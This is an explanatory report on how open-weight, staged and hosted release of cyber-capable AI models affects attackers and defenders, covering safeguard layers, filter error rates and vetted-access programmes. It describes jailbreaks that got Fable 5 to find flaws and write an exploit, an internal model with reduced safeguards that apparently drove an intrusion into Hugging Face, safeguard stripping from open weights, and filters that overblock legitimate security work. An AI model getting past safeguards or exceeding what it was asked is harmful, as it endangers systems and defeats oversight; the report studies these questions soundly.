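# Open and closed release of frontier AI models: effects on cyber attackers and defenders when safeguards differ between developers

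## Open, closed and staged release, and what each lets a developer control

Some AI models can now find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The developer of such a model must decide who may use it and how. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests from there, share it first with a few chosen organisations, or publish it for anyone to download. This choice affects both cyber attackers and defenders, and not all developers make the same one.

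A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because they set how much each part of the input counts towards the answer. Training produces these numbers, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or change its behaviour by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), without asking the developer.

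Users can reach a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a licensed host. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

Possession of the file matters because a model is both information and a tool, as Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access*. A hosted model gives users only the tool, for the uses the developer allows. Publishing the weights hands over the information, and Shevlane argues that no partial disclosure lets a user do only the beneficial things. For example, Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so it published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found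 substitute code online and had a fully working model.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but someone has to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a scale from systems nobody outside the developer knows about to systems whose components are all public. Five positions on or near that scale matter most for cyber security.

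A developer that keeps a model for **internal use only** can log every request and switch the model off at any time. Outsiders get no direct benefit from the model, but it may still affect them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that an internal research model was the main driver of an intrusion into Hugging Face, the central site for publishing open-weight models. The model was running with reduced safeguards (measures meant to stop a model being used for harm). The developer would also lose control if someone stole the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

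Release to **selected partners** has become common for models with strong cyber skills. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release over cyber security concerns (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, went to security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, among others (O’Shei, 2026, *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*). The developer keeps its controls when partners use the model on its servers, but has to rely on contracts and trust when they receive a copy of the weights. Solaiman considers such restrictions on shared weights unreliable because recipients can pass the file on.

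With **public hosted access**, anyone who opens an account can send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The developer can use system-level filters, which are classifiers separate from the model, to screen and block requests and answers. It can also limit how fast a user sends requests, close accounts, or shut the whole system down. When the developer repairs a filter, the fix applies to every user's session at once. The developer sees the request and the answer, but rarely what the user does with the answer.

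In a **staged release**, a developer gives a model to a few chosen users first and to more users, or everyone, later. The last stage can be public weights, as it was with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because it had become better at finding flaws than planned. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5...* that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified a delay on safety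 grounds before. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the framework together, so neither the framework nor the researcher is an independent source.

Z.ai added two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. After that, its only remaining control over the model was the licence, which requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This term may restrain a large cloud company, but it does not stop an attacker from using a private copy. A stage can also end before the developer intends, as in 2022, when the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened hosted access.

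**Immediate public weights** involve no waiting period. According to Commey, Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all had downloadable weights on the day they were announced. From that day, the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and users can ignore any corrected version it publishes. Refusal training, which makes the model itself decline certain requests, is part of the released weights, but users can remove it. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders many casual misusers, though anyone who already has a copy can keep and share it.

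| Form of release | See use | Block a request | Ban a user | Repair a safeguard | Withdraw the model | What outside users gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes (own staff) | Yes | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Selected partners | Yes, if hosted | Yes, if hosted | Yes, if hosted | Yes, if hosted | Yes, unless partners hold copies | Early use of a capable model, for those chosen |
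| Public hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Use without owning the hardware |
| Staged release ending in public weights | Until publication | Until publication | Until publication | Until publication; afterwards only by offering a new version | Until publication | Hosted use first, then the gains of open weights |
| Immediate public weights | No | No | No | Only by offering a new version | No | Privacy, adaptation, a stable version, control over cost, independence |

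Commercial hosts can partly maintain the controls in the last two rows. Many people use open-weight models through these hosts, which can monitor their customers even though the developer cannot. But an attacker can avoid this monitoring by running the model elsewhere.

### What users gain from holding the weights

The clearest benefit of open-weight release is privacy. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending records to a third party. For a security team, the sensitive information includes its own unpatched flaws. Tse and colleagues write that defenders can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own infrastructure for vulnerability research and incident response, which may speed up their work and makes them less dependent on a handful of providers.

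A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that providers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which has made scientific results hard to reproduce. Open-weight models can be cheaper to run, too. Meta, which was promoting its own model, reported that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure for roughly half the cost of using the closed GPT-4o.

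Using open weights depends on having the hardware to run them. The smaller version of gpt-oss runs in 16 GB of memory, but Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for its Kimi K3. Commey therefore counts access from the day a given user can run the model, which may be long after the weights are released. The hardware requirement also limits attackers without money, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

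### Dual use, and the people on each side

Cyber security work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves attack and defence. Suppose an image viewer copies each picture into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fits. If a model finds this vulnerability in the code, the program's maintainer can add the check and release a new version. An attacker can instead use the finding to build an oversized picture that overruns the space and makes the computer run the attacker's own code. Both may have sent the model the same prompt, so a provider may be unable to tell from the text of a dual-use request which of them sent it.

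Z.ai's own test results for GLM-5.3 suggest that a model's skill at finding flaws can differ somewhat from its skill at exploiting them. As KIberblick reports them, the model did slightly better than two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding flaws, but worse than both at exploiting them. O'Shei's stronger claim, that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it, therefore seems too strong. Still, finding flaws is the step that attackers and defenders share.

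After that step, a defender has to worry about every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. Kapoor and colleagues counter that defenders have better access to their own systems and can search them for signs of attack at machine speed.

Neither attackers nor defenders are a single group. *Well-resourced attackers*, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have other options when a developer withholds a model. Commey lists theft of the weights, distillation (training a copy on a hosted model's answers), access bought through intermediaries, and comparable releases from abroad. Any of these may provide an adequate substitute, meaning a model good enough for the task.

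*Opportunistic attackers* have little money or skill and use whatever is easy to get. Withholding a model affects them most because they seldom have a substitute. Their number grows as access becomes cheaper. They can also benefit from the work of better-equipped attackers. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

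*Defenders* are the most varied group. A large software vendor has a security department and can sign a contract with an AI company. The volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, on which that vendor's products may depend, often has no security staff and no way to get such a contract. O'Shei objects that the restricted release of GPT-6 Cyber gives the vendor a head start and leaves the volunteer to deal with whatever automated tools appear.

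### GPT-2 and structured access

The debate about withholding language models began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs but was no use for hacking. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, about nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, four research institutions studied possible misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text, under legal agreements or through a secure interface. OpenAI used what it learned from each version to decide about releasing the next.

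OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during the staged release of GPT-2. This is weak support for staging, because GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of public forums could miss states and sophisticated criminal groups. OpenAI also did not fully control the length of the delay. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated the model and decided against publishing it, while a group at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did.

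OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its next large model, and gave approved users access through an API. Shevlane considered this an early case of what he called structured access, in which the developer designs a controlled interaction between user and system to prevent the user from doing harm or getting around the restrictions. It needs two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering or rebuilding the system, which would let them escape the use controls. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. He answered the criticism that the arrangement concentrates power in technology companies by saying that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them.

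### The marginal-risk test

Structured access is a way to limit harm, but it doesn't show how much harm publication would add in a given case. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing this by an open model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search.

The assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The assessor then identifies the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models increase that risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete.

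They also considered a cyber example, automated vulnerability detection. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Defenders could use such tools too, kept several layers of protection, and paid outsiders to report bugs. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming defenders would continue to have better access to the best detection tools and would invest in using them.

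That verdict dates from 2024. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which had come to be seen as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The disclosures alone do not establish the marginal risk of open-weight models, which depends on what attackers did with them that closed models and older tools would not have allowed.

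The added risk also depends on what a release is compared with. An open-weight model may add a good deal of risk compared with an equally capable closed model whose filters work well, but little compared with a slightly weaker open-weight model released a month earlier. The same argument can then be made for the next release a month later. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can compound into a large rise in total risk even when each looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues keep the test of added risk and would base the level of scrutiny on it, with the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter checks for those well below them. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the test as a complete rule for release, because it neither weighs the benefits of publishing a model against the added risk nor accounts for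 the drawbacks of keeping the model closed.

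## Why closed providers filter cyber requests, and how

A provider that hosts a model can block requests, but each mistaken block wastes an honest user's time or denies them an answer. Providers therefore keep their strictest filters for subjects where they think the model could add serious harm. Cyber security became one of these subjects recently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with filters that cover both exploiting software flaws and hacking more broadly.

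### Thresholds for each kind of danger

Many developers write down in advance which capabilities call for extra protection, in a document usually called a frontier safety framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework typically lists a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyber attacks, and sets a capability threshold for each at which the developer has to add safeguards. A model that crosses the cyber threshold gets extra cyber safeguards, but the developer's treatment of chemistry questions doesn't change.

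OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cyber security. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to be able to find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

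Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which cyber security seems to have a less formal place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. In the card, Anthropic assesses biological threats and autonomy under the policy but covers cyber security in a separate section. Still, Anthropic wrote in June that models of this class had reached a threshold where they present significant risks, partly because of their cyber skills.

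Thresholds are less exact than they sound. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, without stating what test result would have crossed the threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions turn out well. For instance, he agrees that the newest model has not reached the second biology threshold, but he disputes a similar decision about autonomy.

Anthropic varies its safeguards by user and by type of risk. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong cyber and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. Fable 5 already had separate filters for cyber security, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Anthropic planned a programme for biomedical researchers that would remove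 the biology and chemistry filter but keep the cyber filter.

Developers used this method against biological weapons risks before they applied it to cyber security. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In the same year, Anthropic described protections that combined real-time filters, more powerful filters that searched past conversations, and exemptions for some users. Its cyber safeguards now have the same three parts.

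### One request through the layers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the layers work with an example in which a user points the model to the public record of a serious flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and asks for a working exploit with instructions. A security team might want the exploit to check that its fix works, while an attacker might want it to break into sites that haven't fixed the flaw.

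**Refusal training** changes the model itself, so the same weights produce both refusals and other answers. By default, GPT-5.5 may decline to write an exploit and offer something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable software versions or rules for detecting attacks in logs. The model can base this decision only on the conversation and any files or tools the user has connected.

The **system-level filter** can stop the exchange whether or not the model would have answered. OpenAI's filter may flag the conversation and direct the user to the company's vetting programme. SC Media, citing the system card, reported that Fable 5's filter has two stages. The first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the first stage flags. This presumably saves money, since the classifier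 runs on only a small part of the traffic. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. The filter checks answers as well as requests, so it can catch a harmful reply to a request that seemed innocent.

When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This is better for an honest user than a refusal. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, and a security specialist loses the greater skill they chose Fable 5 for.

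**Account monitoring** covers a longer period, because an attack can stretch over many requests, none of which stands out alone. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and people who use the models through other companies' clouds. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Even so, the policy has a drawback for defenders, whose requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems.

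A **ban** is the last layer. The provider can close an account or, for a vetted user, narrow or withdraw the extra access. By then the provider has a history of requests, some account details and, for vetted users, identity documents. A ban prevents further requests, but the user keeps every answer the model has already given.

None of these layers can establish intent from the text. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 met the same exploit request when it came from a user the company had vetted, writing both the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. That level of access did not cover a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised security work, carried it out. Running the exploit is a routine test if the user owns the website and probably a crime otherwise. The web address in the prompt doesn't show who owns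 the site, and a false claim of permission looks the same as a true one.

Anthropic likewise says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Its filter cannot reliably determine either, so Anthropic sorts requests by the kind of activity and decides how to treat each kind.

| Kind of request | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, tampering with logs, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
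| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

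The boundaries block some defensive work along with attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software to test whether it works. It prohibits them anyway because it thinks attackers gain far more from them. Anthropic also describes the activities in the second row as part of security professionals' daily work. Blocking this whole kind of work is a deliberate choice, so better text classification alone would not remove these blocks.

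The rule on finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, and to let it find the rest so that people can fix them. This is close to applying the marginal-risk test to each request. It also implies that the filter should loosen as rival models improve, including open-weight ones.

### Why most blocks can hit legitimate users

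Malicious requests are probably rare, so even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. The following numbers illustrate this but do not describe any real provider.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 cyber requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 999,000 legitimate ones. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests, so it stops 950 and misses 50. It wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones, which comes to 19,980. The filter has blocked 20,930 requests in total, and only 950 of these, or 4.5%, were malicious. In general, if *p* is the malicious share of requests, *c* the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then

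share of blocks that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*. If 1% of the requests were malicious instead of 0.1%, about 32% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the provider blocks requests that score above a cut-off it chooses. A lower cut-off blocks more attackers but also more honest users. The table uses the same million requests and 0.1%, and compares three possible settings of one hypothetical filter.

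| Setting | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.5%) | 800 | 200 | 4,995 | 13.8% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 2%) | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

As the filter gets stricter, it blocks more legitimate requests for each additional malicious request it stops. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops 150 more malicious requests but blocks 14,985 more legitimate ones, or about 100 for each malicious request stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops only 40 more malicious requests and blocks about 750 more legitimate ones for each.

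A filter can be well set even if most of its blocks are mistakes. At the middle setting, the provider blocks about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. This may be worthwhile if the malicious request would have led to a hospital being hacked and each mistaken block delays someone by ten minutes, but not if the attacker could get the same answer from another model. The right setting therefore depends on how much harm a missed request does and whether attackers have an adequate substitute.

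A per-request rate of mistaken blocks can also understate the burden. An AI agent working through a large program may send dozens of requests in one job. If each request had an independent 2% chance of being mistakenly blocked, a job of 50 requests would have a 64% chance of at least one such block. Real blocks are probably not independent but clustered in certain kinds of work, so that some security specialists are blocked all the time while most programmers never are.

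Anthropic has deliberately chosen strict filtering. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the filter blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only the harmless requests in the band. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

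### What providers have published about their errors

Doing this calculation for a real model requires three numbers, and providers have published none of them in a usable form. The closest published figure is from the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct and mistaken blocks together, so it is not a false-positive rate, and it includes the filters for biology, chemistry and distillation. It also averages over all users, most of whom presumably do no security work. If, hypothetically, security work made up 2% of sessions, the filter could interrupt all of them and the average could still be below 5%.

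Other evidence of mistaken blocks is not quantified. Within days of the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic says the filter it introduced at the end of June flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the first one did. OpenAI wrote in May that vetted defenders meet fewer refusals, but gave no refusal rates for them or anyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page last updated in October 2026, warns that even approved users may still have work blocked that they have permission to do.

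The evidence on how the filter affects attackers is stronger than the evidence on defenders. An outside partner tested Fable 5 with single requests for help in planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Outsiders also spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to find faults, without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short test. These results suggest that the filter is hard to get past. But Anthropic chose which of them to publish, and a filter that blocked every cyber request would do just as well on these tests. Outsiders can't tell how close this filter comes to doing that without knowing how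 often it blocks legitimate security work.

### Why providers accept the cost

Providers say they filter cyber requests to prevent harm, and the timing and staffing of Anthropic's work suggest that this is not only for show. Anthropic added blocking cyber filters as its models became better at hacking, and it kept the first Mythos-class model from the public in April 2026 while it worked on safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

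Filters also let a company sell a model that it would otherwise have to withhold. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. The mistaken blocks fall mostly on people in security and biology, and everyone else gets nearly the full model. The company therefore has a commercial incentive to have a filter, but its incentive to make the filter accurate for a minority of customers may be weak. The filter against distillation serves the business more directly by making the model harder for competitors to copy. Anthropic's stated concern is that such copies could reach the public without safeguards, and both motives may be real.

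Government pressure is the motive with the clearest evidence, because it led Anthropic to tighten its filter in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then trained a stricter filter against the reported technique, in close contact with the government, and the controls ended on 30 June. The new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

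Anthropic said the technique had added hardly any danger. In its tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it was trying to get its product back on the market. But if the finding is right, the stricter filter mistakenly blocked more requests from ordinary programmers while adding almost no protection against attackers, who could have used another model. A government that judges a provider by whether anyone can get past its safeguards gives the provider a reason to widen its safety margin, regardless of how much danger a bypass would add.

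Reputation matters too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy its practices to keep up (Amodei, 2026). On this view, a good reputation helps make the whole industry safer, so the wish for one is difficult to separate from the wish to prevent harm. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

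Critics are less willing to rely on the company's judgement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it concerns who should have the power to decide.

Legal liability is the motive for filtering with the least evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions it in the announcements of their cyber safeguards. It is still a plausible reason to filter heavily, because a provider that can read and block requests might find it harder to disclaim responsibility for an attack than a developer that has published its model's weights and lost control of them.

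### Anthropic's release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

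The same essay announced that Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the process of making a model behave as its developers intend. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident led to that decision. The training delay is separate from the release pause, which depends on the filters and has no announced end date. The pause applies to new models, and Fable 5.2 had gone on general release three weeks earlier.

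The earlier arithmetic helps to explain why a company might choose to pause. As a model gets better at hacking, each malicious request that the filter misses can do more damage. The provider can lower the cut-off, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but each further reduction blocks more legitimate requests for a smaller gain. It can also restrict the model to vetted users, or wait until it has a classifier that separates the two kinds of request better, which could let it miss fewer malicious requests while blocking fewer legitimate ones. Anthropic has chosen to wait, which suggests that it did not think lowering the cut-off would be enough this time. Amodei's statement does not specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers failed to catch, or what error rate would be good enough, so outsiders cannot check when the condition has been met.

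The pause delays sales, which counts against the view that Anthropic's safeguards serve mainly a commercial purpose. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that its shares rose on the news. The rise doesn't show why Anthropic made the decision, but it suggests that the decision cost the company less than the lost sales alone would imply.

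Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. The law would make Anthropic's condition for release a legal requirement for its competitors as well. Until such a law exists, the pause applies only to Anthropic's models.

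## Vetted access for defenders

The text of a request doesn't show who sent it, so OpenAI and Anthropic now offer vetted access, which loosens safeguards for users who prove their identity and purpose in advance. Unvetted defenders, who do legitimate security work without this approval, still face the standard safeguards.

When vetting leaves fewer malicious requests to catch, a smaller share of a filter's blocks are correct. In the earlier example, 0.1% of requests were malicious, and 4.5% of the middle setting's blocks were correct. If vetting reduced the malicious share among approved users to 0.001%, the same filter would stop nine or ten malicious requests out of a million and block about 20,000 legitimate ones, so only about one block in 2,100 would be correct. A provider that trusts its vetting therefore has a good reason to switch the filter off for these users, but then the filter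 can't stop someone who lied in their application or stole an approved account.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to have fewer requests blocked. Organisations that needed more permissive models had to wait for an invitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

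In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to grant access by objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate.

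OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current two tiers in August. **Daybreak Blue** gives approved users the general-purpose models without the system-level filter on cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. **Daybreak Red**, which is meant for writing exploits and authorised attempts to break into systems, adds models trained specifically for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

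OpenAI requires applicants to describe their security work, name the account they will use, prove their identity and make formal legal declarations. It decides case by case, and buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an organisation's administrator has to enable Daybreak for chosen staff or projects. Users of OpenAI's Codex app must also switch it on there, so everyday work keeps the standard safeguards.

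OpenAI monitors how approved users work and forbids them from passing their access on to customers. Since 1 September it has required a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login, for every individual Daybreak account. It also encourages users to let an automatic reviewer check an AI agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them, partly because a model with reduced safeguards can do damage that its user never asked for.

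### What the two tiers unlock

OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, including requests to develop exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws), bypass logins and gain more rights on a computer than the user should have.

| Model and access | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Removed the system-level filter | 2.0% |
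| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained the model to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained a newer model to refuse less and to do specialised security tasks | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes the filter but not the refusal training. Without the filter, GPT-5.6 Sol still did not complete 98% of the requests. One request was for a tool that would get around the password store on a Mac and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without the filter.

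The 2.0% comes from a test of work that OpenAI intends for Red, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless. The standard filter might block an analyst studying a piece of malware, even if they never ask for an exploit chain. To judge Blue, one would need to know how many ordinary defensive requests succeed with and without it, but OpenAI didn't publish those figures with these results.

A model that refuses less is not always more capable. In ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol could therefore write exploits in this test, though it refused nearly everything in another. This suggests that its refusals depend on a request's wording and context as well as the technique involved.

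A model that completes 95.0% of advanced requests can refuse few harmful ones, so the protection in Red depends mainly on how OpenAI chooses and monitors users.

Blue has become less useful for the newest models. According to OpenAI's help page at the end of November, Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent researcher who passes every check still faces the standard safeguards on OpenAI's latest general models.

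OpenAI further restricts access to the strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds, and released it first to a select group of Red customers. Other Red customers need separate approval, though OpenAI plans to include them all eventually.

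### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic began with a much smaller group, sharing Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public, through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose participants mainly by how many people depended on their software, while OpenAI at the time mainly checked applicants' identities.

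Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In June the company gave access to about 150 more organisations, from over fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency had received access.

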